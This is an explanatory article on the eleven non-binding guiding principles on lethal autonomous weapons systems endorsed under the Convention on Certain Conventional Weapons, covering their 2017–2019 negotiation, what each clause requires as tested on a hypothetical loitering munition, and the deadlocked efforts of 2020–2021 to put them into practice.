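# The eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems agreed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

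## How the principles were negotiated, 2014 to 2019

The eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are a short, non-binding text about weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Government experts drafted the principles in Geneva in 2018 and 2019, and the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed them in November 2019. The states still had no agreed definition of LAWS at that point.

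The CCW dates from 1980. Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, describe it as an umbrella treaty whose parent text sets the framework and whose protocols each ban or restrict one type of weapon. The original protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, landmines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. States later added a ban on blinding lasers and a protocol on explosive remnants of war. At the end of 2017 the convention had 125 member states, formally called High Contracting Parties. They meet every year, with a review conference every fifth year. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a text by formally objecting.

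The convention belongs to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in armed conflict. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to conduct a legal review of new weapons to check whether some or all uses would be unlawful. The rules on attack require judgements about particular situations, and a weapon that picks its own targets raises the question of who makes those judgements, and when.

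CCW states held informal expert meetings on that question in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 they replaced these with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all CCW states, and told it to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". This mandate allowed the group to recommend a treaty or nothing. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that states left the mandate broad on purpose, because three years of talks had not brought them closer to agreeing on what the problem was.

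### What the 2017 report already contained

The start was delayed because several states had not paid their dues, and the sessions planned for April and August 2017 did not take place. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), Brazil owed most of the debt and had paid nothing since 2010. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty ban. The coalition's reports are partisan, but they describe events at the meetings that the official documents leave out.

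The group finally met from 13 to 17 November 2017, with 86 countries present. By the end of the week, 22 states had called for a ban, and the Non-Aligned Movement, with more than a hundred members, wanted to negotiate new law. As a middle course, France and Germany proposed a political declaration and a code of conduct, neither legally binding. Wareham reports that Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed discussing even political commitments.

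The chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, steered the group away from definitions and towards points that no delegation would block. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the resulting report, which contains early forms of several principles. The group concluded that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including any LAWS that states might develop or use, and this became principle (a) almost unchanged. It also agreed that its work should not hamper civilian research and development, which was the origin of principle (j) on peaceful uses.

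A third conclusion, on responsibility, changed more during the negotiations. In 2017 the group said that states bear responsibility for deploying a new weapon and must ensure accountability for lethal action by their forces. A year later it wrote of "human responsibility" and added that accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2017 the only conclusion on human–machine interaction, the umbrella term for the ways people direct, supervise or limit a weapon, was that it needed further assessment. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that the High Contracting Parties "welcomed" the group's 2017 conclusions, gave it ten more days and confirmed that it would work and report by consensus.

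### August 2018: ten "possible" principles

Gill devoted much of the 2018 session to the human role. One of his slides, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), arranged the vocabulary in columns. A delegation could speak of "maintaining" or "ensuring" "meaningful", "appropriate" or "sufficient" human control, judgment, supervision, involvement or several other nouns.

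The choice between "control" and "judgment" mattered a good deal. Most states wanted people to keep control over a weapon's critical functions, meaning the selection and engagement of targets. A treaty can make this a duty, which a state can then breach. The United States preferred "judgment". It argued in its working paper that machines should help "effectuate the intention" of commanders and operators, and that engineering, testing and training could secure this. On that view, a commander can exercise judgment in deciding to use a weapon even if nobody controls its choice of target afterwards.

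The argument was most intense on Thursday 30 August, when delegations went through the draft conclusions. Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and part of the campaign for a ban, published an account, *Effectuating our intention*, the next morning. Some delegations proposed so many changes that they "essentially rewrote the document" (Acheson, 2018). Gill had also introduced terms that delegations did not expect at that stage, including "human agency" and a "technology lighthouse mechanism", which nobody in the room understood. Acheson also lists "intelligent autonomous systems" as new, although Digital Watch's summary of the 2017 report already contains that phrase.

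Gill's draft also suggested that autonomous weapons might help states comply with the law. The United States had submitted a working paper on such humanitarian benefits, and Australia asked for more detail on them. Several other governments wanted every such reference removed, arguing that most participants did not share the view. As a compromise, the American idea became a separate principle, worded so that "consideration should be given" to using the technology in upholding compliance with IHL, which does not commit any state to the claim that it would work.

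At the end of the session the group adopted its report, with ten "Possible Guiding Principles" in paragraph 21. The states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", which allowed governments with opposite aims to accept the same list. The list does not include the term "human control". The nearest phrase is a "responsible chain of human command and control", ordinary military language for who answers to whom. The term does appear elsewhere in the 2018 report, but only in descriptions of what some delegations had proposed and in an annex that Gill, as chair, wrote on his own responsibility. He observed in the annex that delegations generally viewed human control as a core concept. Neither use committed any state, so a state that disliked the term could accept it there.

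Austria, Brazil and Chile had asked for a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The group instead recommended ten more days of meetings under the existing mandate, and in November 2018 the High Contracting Parties cut that to seven.

### 2019: an eleventh principle and a missing phrase

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia chaired the 2019 talks, which consisted of five formal days in March, two in August and three days of informal sessions. He described his drafting method in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). For an informal meeting in May, he arranged the draft conclusions as sub-points under the ten existing principles. For the next informal meeting, in June, he proposed some of these sub-points as possible new principles. The group kept one of them, on human–machine interaction.

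The principle on human-machine interaction, added in 2019, became principle (c). Such interaction "may take various forms" and occur at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, but it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. How much interaction a weapon needs depends on factors such as the operational context and the capabilities of the whole system. The group placed the new principle directly after (b), on human responsibility, so each later principle moved down one letter. The accountability principle, for example, is (c) in the 2018 report and (d) from 2019 on.

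| 2019 letter | 2018 letter | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | (a) | IHL applies fully to all weapons systems |
| (b) | (b) | Human responsibility for decisions on use |
| (c) | – | Human–machine interaction |
| (d) | (c) | Accountability and the chain of command |
| (e) | (d) | Legal review of new weapons |
| (f) | (e) | Physical and cyber security, terrorism, proliferation |
| (g) | (f) | Risk assessment and mitigation |
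| (h) | (g) | Use of the technology in upholding the law |
| (i) | (h) | No anthropomorphizing |
| (j) | (i) | Peaceful uses of the technology |
| (k) | (j) | The CCW as an appropriate framework |

Supporters of human control failed to get the phrase "human control" into either the new principle or the report around it. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that it disappeared from the final report as a stand-alone phrase at the insistence of the US delegation. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, also names France, Russia and the United Kingdom as vocal objectors. The accounts are compatible, since under the consensus rule one delegation could block the phrase and the other objectors needed only to agree with it. France's objection is odd because, as Acheson points out, its armed forces minister had said earlier that year that France would not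 leave life-and-death decisions to a machine outside "any form of human control".

One argument against "control" was that states used it in different and even contradictory senses, as Australia and the United States complained. According to Gjorgjinski's summary, some delegations added that many weapons already in service do not allow real-time supervision once they are operating. If "control" meant the ability to intervene at any moment, those weapons would not meet that standard. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom proposed substitutes such as human responsibility, supervision or authority. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried to restore the phrase. They could reply that principle (c) is no more precise than the term it replaced. "Human–machine interaction" covers almost anything a person does with a weapon, from writing its software to pressing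 the abort button.

The 2019 conclusions listed by Digital Watch include one that human judgement, the rival American term, is essential to ensure lawful use. "Control" appeared only alongside "judgement", in a reference to "elements of control and judgement" that states still had to clarify. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, still saw the result as progress. In *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019), it welcomed the new principle but repeated that its main worry was the loss of human control over the use of force.

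The last August meeting ran until 3:08 a.m. During that session, Russia exasperated other delegations by insisting that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS, because many existing weapons have it and it is not necessarily a problem. This position follows from Russia's 2018 working paper, which wanted the group to consider future systems with advanced artificial intelligence and leave aside highly automated weapons already in operation. If autonomy defines the category, some of those existing weapons may fall inside it.

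Acheson also reports that when Russia asked for changes in every paragraph, the text went up on a screen with tracked changes, but Ireland and South Africa got no answer when they asked why a passage on gender and racial bias in data had been removed. Acheson, a campaigner, interprets this as deference to military powers. Gjorgjinski, however, restored the passage in his own summary, which needed nobody's consent, much as Gill had done with human control.

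The group had agreed to work on a "normative and operational framework" over the next two years, but that night it left open whether it would develop one or merely clarify and consider it, and how many days it would meet. In return for the omission of "human control", the US delegation said it was open to discussing the concept later, and Austria, Germany, Brazil and Chile said they would hold it to that.

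### November 2019: endorsement, and a declaration elsewhere

The High Contracting Parties met from 13 to 15 November 2019 and endorsed the eleven principles, now without the word "possible". The text is Annex III of the United Nations' *Final report* (2019), document CCW/MSP/2019/9. The endorsement caused little dispute, but delegations argued hard over the mandate.

Gjorgjinski and many states wanted the group's mandate to include the word "development". Russia replied that the group could not widen its own mandate and that the decision belonged to the 2021 review conference. Russia alone also resisted more meeting time. Citing the CCW's finances, it wanted twenty days over two years, while almost all other states wanted thirty. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020) records that the group was given the task of making recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development"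 of aspects of the framework. It would meet for ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021.

For the states that wanted a treaty, the word "development" was the main gain of the week. By then thirty of them supported a ban, counting China, which would prohibit only the use of such weapons. They had also secured a principle linking human–machine interaction to lawful use, but they had given up their central concept and still had no mandate to negotiate. On the text as it stood in 2019, Russia and the United States did better. They conceded a word in the mandate and several statements about law and responsibility that they had not disputed. They accepted no new legal obligation, and principle (k) describes the Convention as an appropriate framework, though it is the one forum in which each of them can block any result.

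On 26 September, seven weeks before the CCW meeting, foreign ministers from dozens of countries endorsed a declaration on LAWS in New York, put forward by the Alliance for Multilateralism, a Franco-German initiative to promote a rules-based international order. The Alliance attached the eleven principles to a few paragraphs of its own and encouraged states to promote their "worldwide application". It also called for the "clarification and development" of a framework, wording that Russia was still contesting in Geneva.

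Article 36, a British non-profit organisation named after the legal review provision, criticised the new framing. Its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) argues that the framing allowed the two governments to say they had delivered the political declaration they had been promising, while the content stayed the same. The criticism is fair, and in one respect the content had shrunk. The political declaration that delegations discussed in 2018 would have set out the necessity of human control, but the ministers' declaration calls for weapons grounded in international law and "state-control", and mentions human control only in the old phrase about the chain of command.

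## What the eleven principles require, tested on one weapon

The text that the High Contracting Parties endorsed in November 2019 has an opening paragraph and eleven lettered clauses. In the opening paragraph, the group affirmed that international law, "as well as relevant ethical perspectives", should guide its continued work, and noted "potential challenges" that the technology poses to IHL. It then affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", wording it had already used in 2018.

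| Principle | Content | Operative word | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including any LAWS | "continues" | Restates law |
| (b) | People keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states consider this across a weapon's life cycle | "must"; "should" for the life cycle | Places responsibility on people |
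| (c) | Human–machine interaction ensures lawful use; its "quality and extent" depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities | "should" | Places responsibility on people |
| (d) | States ensure accountability under applicable law, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control" | "must" | Places responsibility on people |
| (e) | A state determines whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances" | "must" | Restates law |
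| (f) | States consider physical security, safeguards against "hacking or data spoofing", terrorist acquisition and proliferation | "should" | Calls for safeguards |
| (g) | "Risk assessments and mitigation measures" accompany design, development, testing and deployment | "should" | Calls for safeguards |
| (h) | States consider using the technology "in upholding compliance with IHL" and other legal obligations | "should" | Points to possible benefits |
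| (i) | Those who craft policy measures avoid treating the technology as human, or "anthropomorphized" | "should" | Steers the talks |
| (j) | CCW talks and measures do not "hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses" of the technology | "should" | Steers the talks |
| (k) | The CCW "offers an appropriate framework" for the issue, balancing military necessity and humanitarian considerations | "offers" | Steers the talks |

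Only principles (b), (d) and (e) contain "must", and in (d) and (e) the requirement depends on existing law. Principle (e) opens with "In accordance with States' obligations under international law", so it creates no obligation for a state that doesn't already have one. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I and, according to its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), does not regard the Protocol's Article 36 as customary law, though it reviews its weapons as a matter of good practice. It could endorse (e) without changing its position on Article 36.

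The principles are a political agreement and create no new legal obligation. A state takes on new duties under the CCW by consenting to a protocol, and no state had to sign or ratify the principles. Governments also described their purpose differently. The European Union, welcoming the first ten, wrote that they were meant "to guide how States act" and encouraged states to take them into account in national policy. In the commentary by the organisation Article 36, Richard Moyes reads them as guidance for further talks. He points out that principles (i) and (j) both refer to "potential policy measures", which would be pointless if the principles were themselves the policy.

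Moyes dismisses (a) as the defeat of a "straw man", since no state had argued that IHL did not apply to these weapons. He also objects that IHL covers only armed conflict. If a police force used an autonomous weapon outside hostilities, international human rights law would be the main constraint, and the principles never mention it. Human Rights Watch (2019), a non-governmental organisation that campaigns for a ban, complained during the August talks that the draft recommendations gave human rights "very limited attention". Its concerns include algorithmic bias against marginalised groups. It also argues that developing weapons based on artificial intelligence would probably require mass surveillance, which threatens the right to privacy.

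The first objection is right about the history, though principle (a) makes it harder for a government to claim later that some new weapon falls outside the law. The second objection is more serious. The CCW mainly covers armed conflict, and principles (c) and (h) refer to applicable law beyond IHL, so the text does not exclude human rights law. But the failure to mention it was probably deliberate, since Gjorgjinski's summary for the United Nations records disagreement over whether human rights law was relevant at all.

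### A hypothetical munition

A hypothetical case makes it easier to see what principles (b) to (g) require in practice. A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives into it. A commander sends one to search 100 square kilometres for two hours and strike any vehicle that matches a stored radar profile, without anyone approving the individual strike.

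The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) describes three uses of autonomy. A missile may guide itself to a target the operator has chosen, a system may give a commander information for choosing targets, or a weapon may strike targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating it. The munition belongs in the third group. So do anti-tank mines, which the paper cites as lawful to use without intending to hit a specific tank.

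The designer's main task under (g) is to assess how often the munition would match the wrong vehicle. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) gives the example of sensors that detect signals rarely found among civilian objects, such as the emissions of enemy radar. If the stored profile is a signal of this kind, mistakes should be few. If it is the radar echo of a vehicle's shape, a farm lorry may resemble a missile launcher. If the area contains five launchers and 500 civilian vehicles, and the sensor recognises every launcher but mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a launcher, ten vehicles will match and five of them will be civilian.

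The designer can reduce this risk with a narrower profile, a boundary programmed into the navigation software and a timer that disables the warhead after two hours. Under (f), the designer should also consider an enemy who fakes the profile to draw fire onto a civilian vehicle, or who captures and reuses the munition. Principle (c) is relevant to the controls. The American paper calls for an interface that trained operators readily understand and that gives them feedback on the system's status. It notes that studies of accidents, including those in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, often found operator error.

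The legal reviewer works under (e). In the American account, the reviewer checks whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that no use of it could comply with distinction and proportionality. The munition would probably pass, because a force could use it over an empty desert. It is harder to determine whether international law would prohibit it in "some" circumstances. A reviewer might clear it for desert and advise against using it near towns, but would need realistic test results from different kinds of terrain. The United States also recommends a further check when engineers modify a weapon or a force plans to use it in a new way. Adding a second vehicle to the library of profiles would be a reason for a further check.

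Delegations discussed the limits of such reviews in 2019. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, Austria noted that each state conducts them at its own discretion, so they do not produce an international standard. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, added that reviewers may find it difficult to examine functions based on machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data. The reviewer also finishes before anyone knows where the munition will fly, and so cannot know how many lorries will be on a given road on a given afternoon.

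That falls to the commander, who has to apply the rules on attack to this launch. Artillery may fire at an area of land if the area itself is a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex. A hundred square kilometres of countryside will hardly qualify, so the commander relies on the radar profile to satisfy distinction. The United States accepts such reliance only if the weapon selects its targets with "sufficient reliability". For proportionality, the American commentaries list what a commander should take into account:

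- the civilians likely to be in the area while the weapon is operating
- the sensor's performance
- the danger to bystanders when the weapon strikes
- the number of real targets in the area
- the effect of precautions such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruction

Most of this detail comes from IHL and American practice. Principle (c) adds the general instruction to consider context and capabilities. Under (d), the commander must act within a responsible chain of command, so there should be superiors who set the terms of use and someone to investigate if the strike goes wrong.

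### Limits that the text does not set

If the commander doubled the area and the time, the munition would pass over more civilian vehicles and the commander's information would be older, but the principles set no numerical limit on either. Even the breadth of "operational context" is not fixed. Moyes notes in the Article 36 commentary that it could refer to one specific operation or merely to the fact that a system will operate at sea. In 2019, several delegations considered limits on duration and range to be relevant to whether a weapon's use is lawful. Another view in those talks was that human judgement has to come reasonably close in time to the attack, but the group made neither idea a principle.

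A US Department of Defense directive addresses part of the problem by requiring that autonomous weapons complete an engagement in a timeframe consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or seek new human input. In an example the United States gives, the parties negotiate a ceasefire after a commander has authorised an attack, so a strike on the approved target would be "unintended". However, this is one state's policy, and it leaves the choice of timeframe to the commander.

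The principles also do not settle whether a weapon of this kind may target people. If the designer replaced the vehicle profile with the outline of a human body, principles (b) to (g) would apply unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2021) wants a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. In a 2018 text on ethics, which the Arms Control Association reprinted in part, the ICRC suggested that ethical concerns might rule out such weapons and might even restrict weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to human life. The hypothetical munition attacks vehicles, which usually have people in them. In the 2019 talks, some states raised the distinction between people and objects as targets, while Ireland and others thought it irrelevant.

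The principles also don't require that anyone be able to call off the strike. The closest statement is in another part of the 2018 report, which says that human responsibility "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon", as far as this is possible or feasible. In 2019, several delegations wanted more, arguing that control depends on the ability to intervene after activation. Others replied that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can stop it, which is true of a bullet. The principles don't require the designer to fit a data link, but if the munition has one and the commander sees a bus on the screen, the IHL rule on precautions requires the commander to use it.

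### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose that after ninety minutes the munition destroys a lorry full of families leaving the area. Under principle (b), the blame cannot be placed on the machine. But the principle does not require a person to approve each attack, so the commander who launched the munition and waited has complied with it.

Requiring an operator to approve each attack would not guarantee much human judgement or control. The United States points out that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a system's recommendations exercises little judgement. Roff and Moyes (2016), who favour human control, had already made almost the same point in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They argue that pressing "fire" when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not substantive human control.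 American officials conclude that automation can improve judgement by relieving operators of basic tasks, and that machines may make some targeting "decisions". Supporters of human control conclude instead that the person must understand and be able to limit what the weapon does.

Moyes finds a weakness in (b) and (d) that mainly concerns the commander. The chain of command can make a commander accountable for a launch even when that person is not "reasonably responsible" for the result. This happens when an institution authorises a weapon to operate with too much freedom. If the commander knew that lorries often match the profile and that refugees were using the road, the strike was foreseeable and blame is fair. If headquarters had cleared the munition for any terrain and nobody had tested it against lorries, the commander still answers for the launch but had little way to foresee the result.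 Many writers use the term "accountability gap" for a harm that nobody can properly answer for.

The usual reply is that a responsible chain of command closes the gap. Moyes accepts part of this. On his reading of (d), such gaps come from how people organise the use of weapons, not from the technology alone. The United States adds that a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and that designers, procurement officials, commanders and operators each answer for their own decisions under IHL. In the lorry case, investigators could trace the fault to the tester or to headquarters. Automatic logs might make this easier than with older weapons.

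The reply is weaker in law than it sounds. The same American commentaries state that unintended harm from accidents or malfunctions "is not a violation of IHL as such", and that decisions must be judged on the information available at the time. Both rules are reasonable, but together they may mean that nobody in the chain broke the law. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* why prosecutors would also have difficulty. A commander who deliberately sent the munition against civilians could be tried for a war crime, but lawyers still dispute whether recklessness is enough, such as ignoring the chance that a sensor will perform badly in a given environment. Failing to take precautions in attack is not in itself a war crime.

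Bo and colleagues also found that states had agreed on the need for a responsible chain of command but had not worked out what it looks like for these weapons. Some governments describe decisions spread across a network of people, and others describe a single commander whose intent the weapon carries out. Logs may not show who was responsible either, because an investigator can see a machine-learning system's inputs and outputs but often not why one led to the other. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* therefore proposes a legal requirement of explicability, which would prohibit some kinds of system outright.

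On balance, Moyes has the stronger argument. A chain of command ensures that somebody has to answer questions about the lorry, but not that this person could have foreseen the strike, and principle (d) sets no standard for foresight. Limiting the search to one square kilometre for ten minutes, over ground the commander had just observed, would do more to ensure that the accountable person could foresee the strike than adding another signature to the order.

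### Whether autonomy can improve compliance

Principle (h) is the only one that presents the technology as a possible benefit in war. The American case for it starts from the fact that civilians die even when every party obeys the law, often because a commander does not know they are there. In the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), officials list five ways to reduce the danger:

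- Munitions can destroy or disable themselves when they miss or are no longer needed.
- Software can search hours of surveillance video and alert commanders to civilians.
- Planning tools can estimate in minutes damage that once took hours or days to calculate.
- Automated targeting can make weapons more accurate, so that forces fire fewer of them or use smaller warheads.
- Robots and defensive systems can give soldiers under fire more time before they have to shoot back.

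The paper's best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked in hundreds of sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs brought it down. In a later paper, the United States applies the argument to weapons much closer to the hypothetical munition. To stop enemy forces entering an area, a commander can lawfully lay a marked and monitored minefield or shell the approaches. A system that recognises enemy vehicles might harm fewer civilians than either. In that case, the United States argues, using the system might even be a precaution the commander should take.

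This is the strongest part of the case, because it compares the new weapon with what a commander would otherwise use. The older examples support the case less well. A person chose the Thanh Hoa bridge, and the laser-guided bombs only had to hit it. Radar that traces mortar fire and software that estimates blast damage also leave the choice of target to people. These examples show that precision and information can save civilians, but not that a munition will choose correctly among 505 vehicles. The CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find and attack armoured vehicles, is a closer parallel, but the paper describes its design and gives no record of its mistakes.

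Moyes accepts that new weapons may reduce risk compared with older ones, but he objects in the Article 36 commentary that (h) treats technology as a means of compliance. Compliance is something people do, and a commander can always comply by not attacking. The governments that promote (h) would not normally admit that their commanders are breaking the law now, so it is unclear what the technology is supposed to correct. "Reducing risk to civilians" would have been more accurate, and American officials use that phrase in their working papers.

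Other critics doubt the benefit itself. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan argued in 2019 that LAWS could undermine IHL, and Brazil feared that they could dilute accountability. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, challenges the prediction that autonomous weapons will comply better because they do not depend on human ability, on the grounds that armed forces mostly combine people with machines and comparing one with the other is a mistake. The objection applies less to the minefield example, which compares two ways people can use weapons. Whether the munition would do better than the minefield depends on test results and on the traffic in the area. Given the evidence in the American papers, the "consideration" in (h) is about as much as the group could justify.

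### The principles about the talks

The two sides largely agree on principle (i). People who object that an autonomous weapon "cannot apply proportionality" are treating a human duty as the machine's, and Moyes notes that some campaigners make this mistake. The United States adds that "smart" weapons cannot violate IHL any more than "dumb" ones can.

Principle (j) responds to a fear that regulation would hold back civilian technology. The United States wants research to remain unrestricted even if others could use the results in weapons. Moyes replies that the ban on blinding lasers did no harm to civilian lasers, and that states are unlikely to prohibit sensors and computers by accident. He is more concerned that governments might classify some technologies as dual-use and deny them to other countries for political reasons. The group did not define "intelligent autonomous technologies",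 so the scope of (j) is uncertain too.

Under principle (k), the CCW offers "an" appropriate framework, and Moyes stresses that the group did not write "the". Any state that endorsed (k) can therefore support negotiations in another forum without contradicting it. In its 2020 commentaries, the United States went further than the agreed text and called the GGE "the appropriate multilateral forum", praising its military and legal expertise and its reports by consensus.

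## Attempts to put the principles into practice, 2020 to 2023

Under the 2019 mandate, the GGE had two years to turn the principles into recommendations for the review conference of December 2021. The chair for 2020, the Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš, asked governments for written commentaries on the "operationalization" of the principles at the national level. The pandemic forced the group to cancel its June session, so these commentaries became a large part of the year's work.

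Counts of the commentaries differ. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Bruun 2021) lists 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society organisations. *'Autonomous' weapons* (Minor 2020), written for the organisation Article 36, counts 30 from states, perhaps because some arrived late. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council sent one, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Nine states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and Mexico, also wrote a joint commentary.

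Kārkliņš found six recurring points of agreement:

- IHL applies to LAWS and regulates their use.
- The principles apply across a weapon's whole life cycle.
- States need to do more work to determine what type and extent of human involvement or control the law requires.
- States need national measures to ensure that any use is lawful.
- Legal reviewers must pay particular attention to the unique characteristics of the technology.
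- The CCW is still the appropriate framework.

Most of this was already in the principles. On human involvement, however, the governments were admitting that they had endorsed principle (c) without agreeing how much human–machine interaction is needed to use these weapons lawfully.

States also disagreed about the purpose of the principles. Finland and France thought they were ready for national use, which would mean a government could carry them out by adjusting its own procedures. The Non-Aligned Movement wanted further work. Algeria said the principles were "not an end in themselves" and called for a legal foundation for them.

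### Three commentaries

The United States, which opposed new law, proposed conclusions on each principle for the group to adopt. For accountability under (d), it listed the ordinary tools of military discipline: a clear chain of command, military law, procedures for reporting incidents, investigations and punishment. For legal reviews under (e), it recommended that lawyers advise throughout a weapon's development and compare its autonomous features with those of existing lawful weapons. For (h), it wanted a list of ways the technology could reduce the danger to civilians. Much of this was already American practice, so the United States would have had little to change.

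Brazil sent a roadmap, which its foreign ministry's foundation reprinted in FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It sorted the principles into four "paths":

| Path | What Brazil proposed | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States share their laws, directives and rules of engagement | (c), (d), (e), (f) |
| 2 | A network of legal experts identifies the applicable law and any gaps in it | (a), (c), (d), (h) |
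| 3 | Governments, companies and scientists discuss IHL standards for artificial intelligence | (b), (c), (d), (f), (g), (h), (i), (j) |
| 4 | Foreign and science ministries exchange doctrine and work on preventing proliferation | (c), (d), (f), (h), (j), (k) |

Principles (c) and (d) appear in every path because Brazil considered human–machine interaction and accountability central. The United States could have accepted much of this list, but Brazil saw the paths as leading to a new CCW protocol that would establish a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, ban some categories of weapon, and provide for verification. Brazil saw no point in waiting for the technology to mature, because it thought talks might become irrelevant once armed forces had crossed certain thresholds.

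In a companion paper, Brazil tried to settle the long-running dispute over "control" and "judgment" by defining them separately. It used "judgment" for the decision to deploy a weapon, including doctrine and training, and "control" for the operation of the weapon itself, such as requiring a supervisor to enter a password before it switches to fully autonomous mode. Brazil wanted rules on control because a commander can judge well and still get an unintended result. It would have allowed more autonomy in defence against incoming missiles, where people have no time to react, than in attacks on populated areas.

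The joint commentary of the nine states was more specific about what control involves. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, records that one test was whether people can supervise the weapon, interrupt its autonomous functions and stop it from redefining its mission without human approval. (IHRC, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, also campaigns for a treaty.) The munition in the hypothetical case would do badly on this test because nobody can call it back. Minor found at least 14 commentaries that mentioned limits on time and area, though several governments stressed that the right level of control depends on the weapon and the context.

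### Whether existing law is enough

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States thought new law was unnecessary because, under principle (a), IHL already applies fully to LAWS. The United States' *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the September session, called the application of IHL a "foundational premise" and asked for more work on what the existing rules require. Distinction, proportionality and precautions do not depend on the type of weapon, and armed forces have used autonomous functions under these rules for decades. A treaty might also rule out weapons that would spare civilians. Partly for that reason, Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States called a binding instrument counterproductive.

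Supporters of a treaty accepted that IHL applies but denied that this was sufficient. Brazil argued that the existing rules neither ensure responsible use nor provide adequate means of enforcement. Sri Lanka doubted that a machine could replicate human decisions about distinction and proportionality. The American answer, in line with principle (i), is that those decisions are for people to make. But Sri Lanka added that even a perfectly precise weapon would leave open whether it is right for a machine to decide if a person lives or dies. Pakistan worried that states will go to war more readily if they no longer risk their own soldiers. Principle (a) doesn't address this danger, because IHL regulates how parties fight and not whether they go to war.

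Both camps could therefore quote the same sentence, opponents of a treaty to argue that "apply fully" leaves no gap to fill, and supporters to argue that it sets a minimum on which states can build. The CCW's history favours the second reading, at least as a matter of logic, because IHL already applied to blinding lasers when CCW states banned them. China suggested in September 2020 that a treaty on LAWS should follow that example. The precedent is imperfect because the laser protocol dealt with a particular kind of device, whereas autonomy is a function that mines, missile defences and loitering munitions may all have.

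In practice, the dispute was about who decides how much human involvement is enough. If states only clarify existing law, each government can keep its own interpretation. A treaty could set a common standard if states could agree on one. States had just told Kārkliņš that the question was open, so the case for further common rules was strong, whatever their legal form.

The September 2020 session did not bring the camps closer. By Human Rights Watch and IHRC's count, at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control". Bruun reports that the United Kingdom and the United States preferred "human–machine teaming". According to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene*, more than 65 CCW states backed group statements calling for a binding instrument. That is just over half of the 125 parties, though backing a group's statement commits a government to less than making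 its own. Russia stayed away because some delegations took part online, and later insisted that the session had "no official status".

### The 2021 deadlock

Gjorgjinski, who had replaced Kārkliņš before the September session, could not get the group to agree on a report, so in April 2021 he issued a summary in his own name. According to Digital Watch, the summary covers several possible outcomes: a treaty, a political declaration that might build on the principles, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practices, or no further legal measures. Gjorgjinski also suggested points on which states might agree. One was that a human operator or commander should exercise judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon and how it is used.

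The Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve chaired three more sessions between August and December 2021. The group noted that the principles "may be further developed and elaborated", but it could not agree on any conclusions or recommendations. Pecsteen, too, had to attach a chair's summary to the report, and after two years of talks the states had agreed on nothing new of substance.

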